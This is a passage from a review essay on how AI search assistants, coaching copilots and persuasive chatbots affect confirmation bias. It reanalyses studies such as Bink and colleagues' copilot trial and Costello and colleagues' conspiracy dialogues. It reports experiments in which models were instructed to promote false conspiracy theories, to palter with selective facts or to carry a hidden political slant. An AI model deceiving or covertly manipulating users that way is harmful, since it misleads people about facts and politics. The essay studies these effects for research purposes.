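When an answer includes three studies on each side, the evidence cancels out and both readers keep their original views, but when it includes all ten, they nearly agree. An experimenter who saw no change after the evenly split answer might blame the readers' stubbornness, even though that answer gave them no reason to change their minds.

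In their experiment on mixed evidence, Lord and colleagues gave students one study on each side, so a fair-minded student had little reason to change position. The students can be faulted for reporting that they moved further apart, but not for failing to converge.

Giving each side space in proportion to its evidence is better than giving both sides equal space, but counting studies is a poor way to measure the evidence. Suppose eight studies with 500 people each find that coffee is harmful, and two with 18,000 people each find that it is not. In a 300-word answer, equal space would give the evidence of harm 150 words. Counting studies would give it 240 words, and counting participants would give it 30. If the studies are equally well designed, the number of participants is the best guide of the three, because larger studies estimate an effect more precisely.

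Word counts are still a crude signal of how strong the evidence is on each side. Thirty words might be too few to explain a risk that is rare but serious for someone with a particular heart condition. An assistant can instead state the balance of evidence directly, for example by saying that the large studies found no harm but a few small ones did. It can then use as many words as it needs to explain the rare risk.

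Whether a broader answer helps also depends on what the narrow answer left out. Leung and Urminsky point out that when false claims are common, as they were about Barack Obama's birthplace, broader results will show them to some people who would not otherwise have seen them, but would dilute them for people whose own search would have returned mostly false claims. An assistant that adds the other side automatically would need to check whether a credible one exists. Some questions, such as what the Eiffel Tower's opening hours are, don't need a second perspective.

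Many contested questions mix facts with values, and an assistant can weight the two sides by evidence only on the facts. Studies can show whether the death penalty deters murder, but not whether it is wrong for a state to kill. An assistant could tell the user how strong the evidence on deterrence is, then present the main moral arguments on both sides fairly. If people respond as they did in Guess and Coppock's experiment, supporters and opponents would shift their views about equally on deterrence, and opponents would shift less on the death penalty itself.

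None of these experiments compared equal space with proportional space in answers written by an AI. A researcher could give each person a one-sided, equal or proportional answer about a disputed fact. Asking people what they believed beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later would show whether the proportional answer brought them closer to the evidence. Asking whether they trusted the assistant would show whether giving a proportional answer lost it the goodwill that Infobot gained by treating both sides as equals.

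## Assistants that coach users instead of answering

The assistants described so far all answer the user's question. A coaching assistant leaves the answer to users, asking what they have found and suggesting ways to check it. The hope is that they will keep checking what they find in later searches. Such an assistant would not have to decide how much space each side deserves. In the main trial of the idea, by Bink and colleagues, people with a coaching copilot opened fewer sources than any other group, and it is unclear whether the coaching improved their answers.

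### A copilot beside a wrong overview

The researchers recruited 261 people online for the trial and randomly assigned each of them one medical question and one search page. The questions were whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction (a pulling treatment) helps with low back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, melatonin works and the other two treatments do not.

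One group saw plain links. A second group also saw an AI overview written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. To catch people who relied on the overview alone, the researchers instructed the model to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the medical question directly. The third group had the links, the same kind of wrong overview, and the copilot, which ran on the same model. The copilot used a Socratic approach, guiding people with questions. Its advice drew on a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context. The copilot had no access to the search page, so it could not detect that the overview was wrong.

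Before the trial, Bink and colleagues registered four predictions. They expected people with the copilot to answer correctly more often, feel more confident, open more results and type more queries. The tests supported none of these predictions.

| | Plain links | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
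| Results opened per person (recalculated) | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Confidence in the answer (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The row on results opened per person differs from the published averages of 2.00, 1.88 and 1.62, which seem to leave out everyone who opened nothing. The trial recorded 311 clicks from the 166 people who opened a result, or 1.87 each, which matches the overall average in the paper. Bink and colleagues found no significant difference between the published averages. But when the people who opened nothing count as zeros, the copilot group opened about 60% fewer results on average than the group with plain links. The copilot advised people to leave a page and compare it with others, so this is close to the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

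### Did the copilot repair the damage?

Bink and colleagues write that accuracy with the copilot "matched baseline levels", meaning accuracy with plain links, even though the copilot group saw an incorrect overview. They base this on a test that found no significant difference. After adjusting for the topic and participants' familiarity with it, the odds of a correct answer with the copilot were 0.49 times the odds with plain links (p = 0.043). This was not significant because the researchers, who were testing four predictions, had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125.

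A strict threshold protects against announcing an effect that isn't there. It does not turn a missed threshold into evidence of equality. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the published coefficient and its standard error, is:

exp(−0.71 ± 1.96 × 0.35) = 0.25 to 0.98

An interval that matches the stricter threshold runs from about 0.21 to 1.18, so the copilot group may have done about as well as people with plain links, or much worse. The observed difference was 14 percentage points. To show that the two groups did equally well, the researchers would have had to choose a difference small enough to ignore, say five points, and show that the whole interval lay within it.

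They also suggest that the coaching may have softened the effect of the wrong overview. That comparison is between the copilot group and the overview group, which the published analysis never tests directly. The copilot group was 9 points ahead, and a rough 95% interval for the lead is:

9.0 ± 196 × √(0.432 × 0.568 ÷ 81 + 0.522 × 0.478 ÷ 92) = −6 to +24 points

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The copilot may well have helped, but a trial would need roughly 480 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 9-point lead.

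Even a clear lead for the copilot group would not have proved that the coaching itself helped, because people who spent their time in the chat may have paid less attention to the overview. In that case, an unrelated activity in the same panel might have protected them too. The trial also had no group that used the copilot without a wrong overview, so it can't show what coaching does for someone whose search page is accurate.

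The same objection applies to the results on confidence. The copilot group's confidence was only a quarter of a point lower than that of the group given plain links, on a seven-point scale (p = 0.298), which is not firm evidence that the copilot lowered confidence. Bink and colleagues interpret the difference as a possible sign of humility, since the copilot's questions may have made people aware of what they did not know.

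### Three minutes of chat

The copilot was optional, but 89 of the 92 people who had it used it. In 92% of cases they used the chat before searching. They exchanged an average of 5.35 messages each way, over about three minutes. The researchers estimated that the whole study would take seven minutes and paid everyone £1, so a participant who wanted to finish on time had already used much of that time before opening a page.

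Bink and colleagues think this trade-off largely explains why accuracy did not improve. People who opened at least one result answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. About 4 points of that gap would have appeared even if opening a result had made no difference within any group, because the people with plain links opened more results and also had no false overview to mislead them. The other 18 points could come from what people read or from the kind of people who choose to read.

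Even if reading caused all 18 points of the difference, the copilot group's accuracy would have risen by only about 8 points (0.428 × 18) if it had opened results as often as the group with plain links. That is a little over half of the 14-point difference between the two groups. Lost reading time therefore probably matters, but the false overview may also have misled people despite the coaching.

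Each additional exchange was associated with about 23% higher odds of a correct answer, and the researchers write that sustained engagement improves performance. However, the association was not significant (p = 0.105), and they had left out unusually long chats and people who gave up after one exchange. Patient people may also both chat for longer and answer more carefully.

Participants who gave up at once had typically asked the medical question and found that the copilot would not answer it. The paper's title, "Can you tell me?", comes from one participant's request. Another wrote to the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". A third complained afterwards that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Several compared it unfavourably with Google or ChatGPT, from which they had learned to expect an answer.

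Others liked being questioned. One said the copilot "made me think rather than just searching without thinking", and another compared it to active learning. In the chats, people talked about peer review, scanning results before clicking and checking a claim on several sites. They already knew some of this, since they named the medical database PubMed and Britain's National Health Service as sources they already trusted. One person thought that a secure web connection made a site trustworthy. People were willing to discuss how to judge a source, but most of them then opened no sources.

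### Why nearly every first click went to a "yes"

Bink and colleagues also looked at which results people chose. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the excerpt under each link by whether it answered the medical question with yes, no, both or neither. One of the researchers labelled 100 excerpts by hand and agreed with the model well beyond chance. They then considered only the 166 first clicks.

| Excerpt answers the question with | Share of results shown | First clicks |
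|---|---|---|
| Yes only | about 39% | 93 |
| No only | about 19% | 3 |
| Both or neither | about 42% | 70 |

Of the 96 clicks on one-sided excerpts, 93 (96.9%) were on excerpts that answered yes. The pages offered about two yes excerpts for every no excerpt, so if people had clicked in proportion to what was shown, about 64 of the clicks (67%) would have been on yes excerpts. The difference of 29 clicks is far too large to be due to chance.

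It does not prove a congeniality bias, though, because the researchers asked people only how familiar they were with the topic, not what they believed before they searched. All three questions were about whether a treatment helps, so a bias towards yes answers or a wish for good news would lead people to the same links. Bink and colleagues themselves describe a preference for positive information and compare it with White's 2013 work.

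The 97% figure is suspiciously high, and something other than belief probably contributed to it. When White and Horvitz showed balanced results in random order, people who already believed in a treatment gave 70% of their clicks to pages saying that it helps. Even if everyone in the copilot trial had been such a believer, combining that preference with a supply of two yes excerpts to one no gives an expected share of only about 83%.

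Position is the most likely explanation. The results appeared in the search engine's order, and people opened results about three places down on average. But the 67% describes the whole page, including results that many people never reached. The data are public, so anyone could check this by comparing yes and no excerpts that appeared in the same position.

A click also doesn't show why someone made it. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), who study voice search, describe an earlier experiment by Suzuki and Yamamoto in which records of queries and reading time showed no confirmation bias. Ji and colleagues argue that such records are too coarse to determine what happened in the reader's mind.

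People's answers followed a similar pattern to their clicks. Accuracy was 89.4% for melatonin, the only question whose correct answer was yes, but 41.7% for antioxidants and 32.6% for traction. That works out at 187 yes answers out of 261, or 72%, although yes was correct for only a third of the participants. The lean towards yes can't be separated from other effects specific to melatonin, which many travellers have heard works. The false overviews also pushed people towards yes on the other two topics.

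The melatonin overview made the opposite error, saying that melatonin does not help, and few people followed it. About 56 people were assigned a melatonin page with the overview, and only nine people across all three groups answered that melatonin does not help. A false no may be less persuasive than a false yes, or the links below the overview may have contradicted it too plainly.

### Considering the opposite

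The copilot asked people to think carefully in general, but psychologists have had more success with a narrower request. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several errors of judgement happen because people overlook possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on judging new evidence about social issues and the other on testing an impression of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

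The prompt's wording explains much of its effect. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes the prompt about evidence as asking people whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who only tries to be fair can check their reasoning, find it fair and carry on, as Taber and Lodge's participants may have done. The 1984 question gives people a comparison to make. If the coffee drinker dismisses a study because it relied on people's memory of what they drank, he has to ask whether he would have objected to the same method in a study that found coffee harmless.

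Researchers disagree about why the exercise works. In one account reviewed by Axt and To, people average the two possibilities. In another, thinking of an alternative makes people less certain, so they choose answers closer to the middle of the scale. In a third, people judge an outcome as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and the exercise makes the other outcome easier to imagine.

If the exercise only moves people's beliefs toward the middle, it helps those who are too sure and harms those who are rightly sure. Someone who is 95% certain that smoking causes cancer gains nothing by dropping to 75%. Imagining the opposite search term has the same problem. Leung and Urminsky found that it brought beliefs closer together without supplying any new facts. The exercise can do more during a search, because users can then look for the evidence they imagined.

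There is some evidence that thinking in opposites changes how people test an idea as well as how they rate it. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, participants trained to use opposites solved Wason's number task significantly more often.

Axt and To describe a study in which people looked at data on whether a taste for risk predicts success as a firefighter. Explaining a second possible relationship helped them read the data more accurately, but a follow-up suggested that this works only if people find the alternative believable. A coffee drinker who can't think of a plausible way coffee could harm him will therefore get little from being prompted to come up with one.

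An assistant could supply the opposing arguments itself. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared two versions of the exercise on people who had read about a study and then learned that it was invented. In one version, they were given an example and had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion. In the other, they read three ready-made arguments, called counter-speech, and spent time thinking about them. According to the paper's full title, counter-speech and training people to be aware of the bias are both effective. Counter-speech is convenient for a copilot because reading three arguments takes less effort than writing them.

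### Prompts during an AI search

Two experiments have put metacognitive prompts, which are questions that ask people to think about their own thinking, beside a working AI search tool. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) asked 40 students at the University of Texas to research how AI is affecting education. The students used Perplexity, an AI search service that answers with links to its sources, and took notes for an essay. For half of them, questions such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" appeared above the notes. The students believed that a program sent these questions, but a researcher was watching their screens and choosing when to send them.

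Students with prompts covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for the others (p = 0.006). The pros and cons of something counted as separate topics, so the count partly reflects how one-sided the searching was, which a remedy should change. Students with prompts were also more likely to follow up an idea with further questions (80% compared with 50%). The reported p-value for this difference is 0.047, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.10. Students with prompts opened 3.75 sources on average and the others 2.75, but this difference could be due to chance.

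The students rated the prompt about missing perspectives as the most helpful. One realised that Perplexity had listed only positive effects and asked it for negative ones. Another noticed that they had looked up only the advantages. The researcher sent this prompt when a student seemed stuck on one viewpoint, often just as the student was about to type a new query, so it was relevant and easy to act on. Prompts that appeared while students were writing sometimes annoyed them or went unread. When asked to sum up what they had learned, one student had Perplexity write a summary first.

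*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, replaced the hidden researcher with software and tested it on 146 people searching with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some researched whether to ban social media for under-16s, and others whether to allow music during school exams. The researchers chose the social media question to be the more controversial of the two, and participants also knew more about it.

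| Average | Social media, no prompts | Social media, prompts | Music, no prompts | Music, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 7.39 | 7.35 | 5.95 | 9.25 |
| Spread of queries | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Sources opened | 2.61 | 2.76 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| Search time (minutes) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 21.4 |

The prompts led people to search more broadly mainly on the music question. They hardly changed how many sources people opened or how long they spent. The prompts therefore had less effect where confirmation bias should be stronger, on subjects people already have opinions about.

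The spread of queries is also an imperfect measure of balance. A language model turns each query into a list of 384 numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers average a person's lists and calculate how far each query lies from that average:

spread = average of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between a query's list and the person's average. A coffee drinker who asks about caffeine and memory, then running, then mood, would get a high spread even though all three might be searches for benefits. If he asked about the benefits of coffee for the heart and then about the risks, his spread would probably be lower, because the two questions use nearly the same words. Neither experiment measured whether people's queries agreed with what they already believed.

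People who received prompts in the second experiment felt more confident in their final judgement. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, people with the copilot were slightly less confident. Neither change is good or bad in itself. Someone who has looked at more sides of a question may be right to feel more confident, but these questions had no correct answer to check that confidence against.

The weaker result with software may have come from the timing of its prompts. After the opening prompts, the software showed the rest in a fixed order, about one every two and a half minutes, waiting only for a pause in typing. It checked whether people had opened sources or asked follow-up questions, and praised them if they had, but it showed the prompt about missing perspectives whether or not the search was one-sided. In the earlier study, the human researcher gave that prompt only to students who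 needed it. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that timing was the reason.

*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias both in how people treated individual snippets of information and in their overall beliefs. The bias remained strong in their beliefs, and neither working with an AI nor receiving guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference. The findings are preliminary, and the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Still, prompting advice teaches people to get what they want from the model more efficiently, so it does little to correct the bias if they want agreement.

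Warnings attached to the answer seem to work selectively. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested live warnings shown beside people's AI chats. Participants reported checking important or doubtful claims more often, but they usually carried on without responding to the warning, and direct scrutiny of the answers did not rise significantly. They rated 80% of the warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful, compared with 58% of those about flattery or sycophancy, though the second figure is based on only 60 ratings. People may find it easier to accept that a claim needs checking than that the assistant has been telling them what they want to hear.

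### Nudges, boosts and what lasts

Bink and colleagues chose coaching partly on principle. A nudge, such as hiding or reordering results, changes how choices are presented and works whether or not the user understands it. Coaching is a boost, which teaches the user a skill without changing the choices. They argue that boosts respect people's freedom more, and that the benefit may last after people stop using the assistant.

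The distinction between a boost and a nudge is less clear in a chat window. The copilot was meant as a boost, but adding a chat panel also changed the page, and the clearest change in behaviour was that people opened fewer results. A prompt that appears whenever a search becomes one-sided is also partly a nudge, since it works through its timing and might not teach people anything. In practice, the difference between the two shows in how people search when the prompt doesn't appear.

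No one has run that test on a search copilot, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *Consider the Opposite* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment with 132 participants that taught students this strategy. Some watched an instructional video, some also practised, and some practised and received feedback on their answers. Students who received feedback did better on confirmation-bias problems than those who did not. Feedback that explained the solution step by step worked no better than feedback that only gave the correct answer. None of the groups did better on problems involving other biases.

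People can learn the skill, but feedback seems to matter, and the skill applies mainly to tasks like the ones they practised. Axt and To report that earlier researchers thought such training needed plenty of practice, a clear standard of success, feedback on the specific task, and a learner who admits they need to learn. A three-minute chat about one medical question offers little practice. The copilot also had no information about whether its user had reached the right answer, so it could not give feedback on it. Several users told it they saw no need to learn anything.

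An assistant that changes people's beliefs may not improve their ability to judge claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) compared how well people judged claims with the AI's help and how well they did later without it. The researchers propose Socratic questioning as a better way to build the skill, but the main Socratic trial unfortunately ended after a single session.

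A boost could also backfire if people apply it only to unwelcome sources, and the heart disease experiment gave some reason to worry about skilled searchers. Training people to consider the opposite is safer in this respect than training them to be critical in general, because it teaches them to apply the same standard to both sides.

### What a better coach would do

The evidence favours a copilot that answers first and coaches briefly afterwards, but this is an inference because no trial has compared the two orders. People came to the copilot for an answer, and withholding it took up time they might have spent reading. If the coffee drinker asks about benefits, the copilot could answer straight away and then ask what he would expect a study that found harm to have measured. If he ignored the question, he would lose a few seconds.

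The copilot should also have access to the user's queries and search results. The one that Bink and colleagues built relied on people to describe what they had found, but most of them had not looked yet. With this access, it could point out, for example, that all four queries so far were about benefits, which is roughly what the hidden researcher did for the students using Perplexity. It could also put its advice beside the relevant link. Participants asked for something similar, such as a trust rating when they hovered over a link or a helper that stays in the background until called. Giving the copilot this access would reduce users' privacy, because it has to keep a record of a search to recognise that the search is one-sided.

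When the user cannot think of an opposing argument, the copilot should offer one. A student in the Perplexity study suggested this, and it would avoid exchanges like the one in which a frustrated participant told the copilot, "I really don't know what you want me to say". The argument has to be believable, so if there is no serious opposing case, the copilot should explain the evidence instead of inventing one.

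Coaching should probably target what people write down or take away, as well as what they open. In *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, Wolfe and Britt assigned 86 participants to argue for or against the side they preferred, and told some of them to research both sides. Participants given that instruction used more material from the other side in their essays. People's notes predicted one-sided essays, but their search patterns did not. A person can open five balanced pages and copy out only the parts they agree with. A copilot built into a note-taking tool could prompt them about what they left out while they are still taking notes.

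To test such a design fairly, researchers would need to change the existing trial in several ways. They could cross the copilot with three kinds of page (no overview, a correct one and a wrong one) so that its effect does not depend on a planted error. The correct answer should be yes for half of the questions, and the trial would also need controls that separate agreement from a preference for yes or for good news. A week later, all participants should search again without the copilot to show whether those who were coached still look for the other side when nothing on the page reminds them to.

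## Assistants that argue against the user's view

An assistant that argues against a user's view first finds out why the user holds it, and then answers those reasons. If a man who thinks coffee is harmless says that his grandfather drank it all day and lived to 94, the assistant can reply that one person's long life is weak evidence about the average risk. A balanced assistant gives everyone who asks about coffee much the same summary of the heart studies, which would not address the grandfather's example, even though that may be the real reason for the man's belief.

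An assistant that argues against the user's view might prevent much selective exposure. In the standard experiment, people can tell from an article's title which side it takes and skip it. In a conversation, the opposing argument comes as a reply to something the user has just written, so they have probably read some of it before they could decide to avoid it. They may also want to read it so they can answer it, since Hart and colleagues found that people prefer information that contradicts their views when their next task requires it. These are inferences, because the main experiments on arguing assistants measured what people believed afterwards, not what they chose to read.

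### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most of the evidence comes from a method that *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

1. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence that convinces them.
2. A language model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, condenses the description into one sentence, and participants rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that it is true. Anyone below 50 leaves the study.
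3. The model receives the person's reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory is wrong. They exchange three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chats with the model about something else.
4. Participants rate the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 27% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief had hardly changed since the conversation, and the 95% confidence interval at two months ruled out a rebound of more than about 2.3 points.

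The published effect sizes, d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, make the change look larger than it does in points. Dividing the change in points by d shows that the researchers used a standard deviation of about 15. Ratings had little room to vary before the conversation because everyone had to start in the upper half of the scale. In a later experiment by the same team, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. A drop of 10.9 points in that experiment gives a d of 0.70 with the standard deviation from before the conversation and 0.44 with the one from after. Points are therefore safer for comparing these studies.

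In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. Their archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), revised that September, lists 2,094 participants after screening and still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis and may change slightly. The main finding doesn't depend on that dataset alone. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in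 two independent experiments.

### Facts, tone and length

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. They used GPT-4 in a first study of 1,290 people and GPT-5.2 in a second study of 903.

| Version | Model | Drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
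| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Original conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. However, the instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them people respond to. The comparisons in the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so warmth, length or an appearance of neutrality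 could each contribute a few points undetected.

The single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation. This result matters most for a search assistant, because a single message is close to an ordinary answer. A copilot may therefore not need to argue at length with the coffee drinker if it knows his reasons before it replies.

Facts seem to change a belief much less when they don't address a person's own reasons for holding it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. A conversation with a language model lowered belief in people's own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. A fixed list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point. This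 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the model also did things the list could not. For example, when little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied more on questions and on advice to wait for evidence.

The longer-term results of these two experiments were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, another gunman was found near Trump, and people who had argued with the model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the gunman. After the Kirk experiment, the earlier conversations made no difference to beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church, but they were associated with slightly lower belief in conspiracies generally.

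Tailoring to a person's values may work as well as tailoring to their information. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The two kinds of conversation did equally well, and both did better than simply telling people that their claim was false. Both also checked the person's claims, so the result doesn't show that facts are unimportant. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that the same approach also worked on older and more hateful ideas.

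### Whether it matters that the speaker is a machine

People might accept correction from an AI because they think it is impartial, or because they aren't embarrassed to admit a mistake to it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) told some of its 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all of them were talking to GPT-4o. The label made no detectable difference to how much the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs.

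The size of the effect depended on the kind of belief. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points, but other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by only 5. A mistaken idea about coffee belongs with the second kind. Some of those 5 points may not reflect persuasion, because the experiment had no comparison group that chatted about an unrelated topic, and ratings in the control group of *Just the Facts* drifted down by 1.4 points.

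Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result when they varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had doubts about the COVID-19 vaccine, and had them argue about a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with an unrelated chat, the argument lowered belief by 7.9 points among people who knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

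Part of that gap may exist because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner was a machine, leaving about 180 in that group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would lower the average from 13.8 to about 9 points, close to the result for the AI label. That is the worst case, and some of the gap is probably real. Either way, a copilot can't honestly pose as a journalist, so 7.9 points is the better guide to what it could achieve on a health question.

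An assistant is less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control works as its supporters hope. Without a warning about bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when people first read that the model had learned from sources that favoured the other party and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with one of that party's leaders.

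The warned participants wrote more and argued more, as people do when defending a view. Afterwards, they were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

### Debates and devil's advocates

An assistant can also stage a debate in which two AI models defend opposite answers to a question and the user judges between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared this with a single adviser arguing for one answer, using claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, even if they had started with strong beliefs. Debate also led to fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

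A single adviser can mislead a user by leaving out the best objection, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to raise it, so the user depends less on one model choosing the right side. However, this evidence comes from people judging claims in a controlled setting, and it is unclear whether a debate would lead them to open more sources they disagree with when they search on their own. They could also read only the debater they agree with. Debating a settled fact risks false balance, because each side gets an advocate even if its evidence is weak.

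A devil's advocate assistant argues against whatever the user believes, even when the opposing case is weak. In *Grass is Truer On The Other Side*, Nguyen and Adesope (2025) have proposed three online experiments on whether a chatbot that offers other perspectives can reduce confirmation bias towards news on social media. They expect it to work by shifting people's attention away from themselves. For AI-assisted search, such experiments would be most useful if they recorded what people read afterwards as well as what they believe, because a user could become less sure of an opinion and still pick the same sources, or keep the opinion and begin to read more widely.

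### Persuading people of things that are false

The same method can make people believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each chose a theory they felt uncertain about, and a model argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except in the version they told to be accurate. An AI fact-checker then scored the claims in each conversation.

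| Model | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82% |

The models were not consistently better at changing average beliefs when they argued for the truth. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When instructed to promote a theory, it mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. An instruction to use only accurate claims also helped with GPT-4o, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory once it began listing facts.

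With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

Participants' judgement of the conversation did little to protect them. In the first two experiments, they rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. People who half believe a theory apparently find support for it helpful. However, in a pooled analysis in the same paper, the model that argued against the theory got higher ratings, which is hard to reconcile with those results and with the paper's own conclusions.

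A chatbot can also move opinions through an undisclosed political slant. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues with 299 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers secretly told a model to answer as a radical Democrat or a radical Republican, or gave it no such instruction. After a few exchanges, people's views on obscure topics such as covenant marriage moved towards the model's, as did the way they divided a city budget between schools, welfare, veterans and public safety. About half of those who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and they were influenced just as much as the rest.

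That seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning reduces persuasion. The timing may explain the difference. Their participants read the warning before the conversation and argued back, whereas Fisher and colleagues asked about bias at the end, after people had taken in the arguments. The topics may matter too. Someone who has never thought about covenant marriage has no argument ready, even if they notice that the chatbot is conservative. By contrast, in the experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, an assistant that disagreed with people about familiar political issues barely shifted their attitudes.

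Two 2025 studies of political persuasion, both cited in *Just the Facts*, also suggest that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from factual material. Lin and colleagues found that AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections became far less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, on British political issues, the most effective instruction was to use large amounts of facts and evidence.

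However, material only has to look factual to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average of 11.9. Among the newer models, Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. The models could mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering, which a user would not detect by checking citations.

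### When a changed mind is a corrected one

Weakening someone's belief corrects them only if the belief was wrong. That was mostly a safe assumption in the early trials, because they dealt with conspiracy theories. It isn't safe for a search assistant, because many of the people who ask it about coffee already have a reasonable view.

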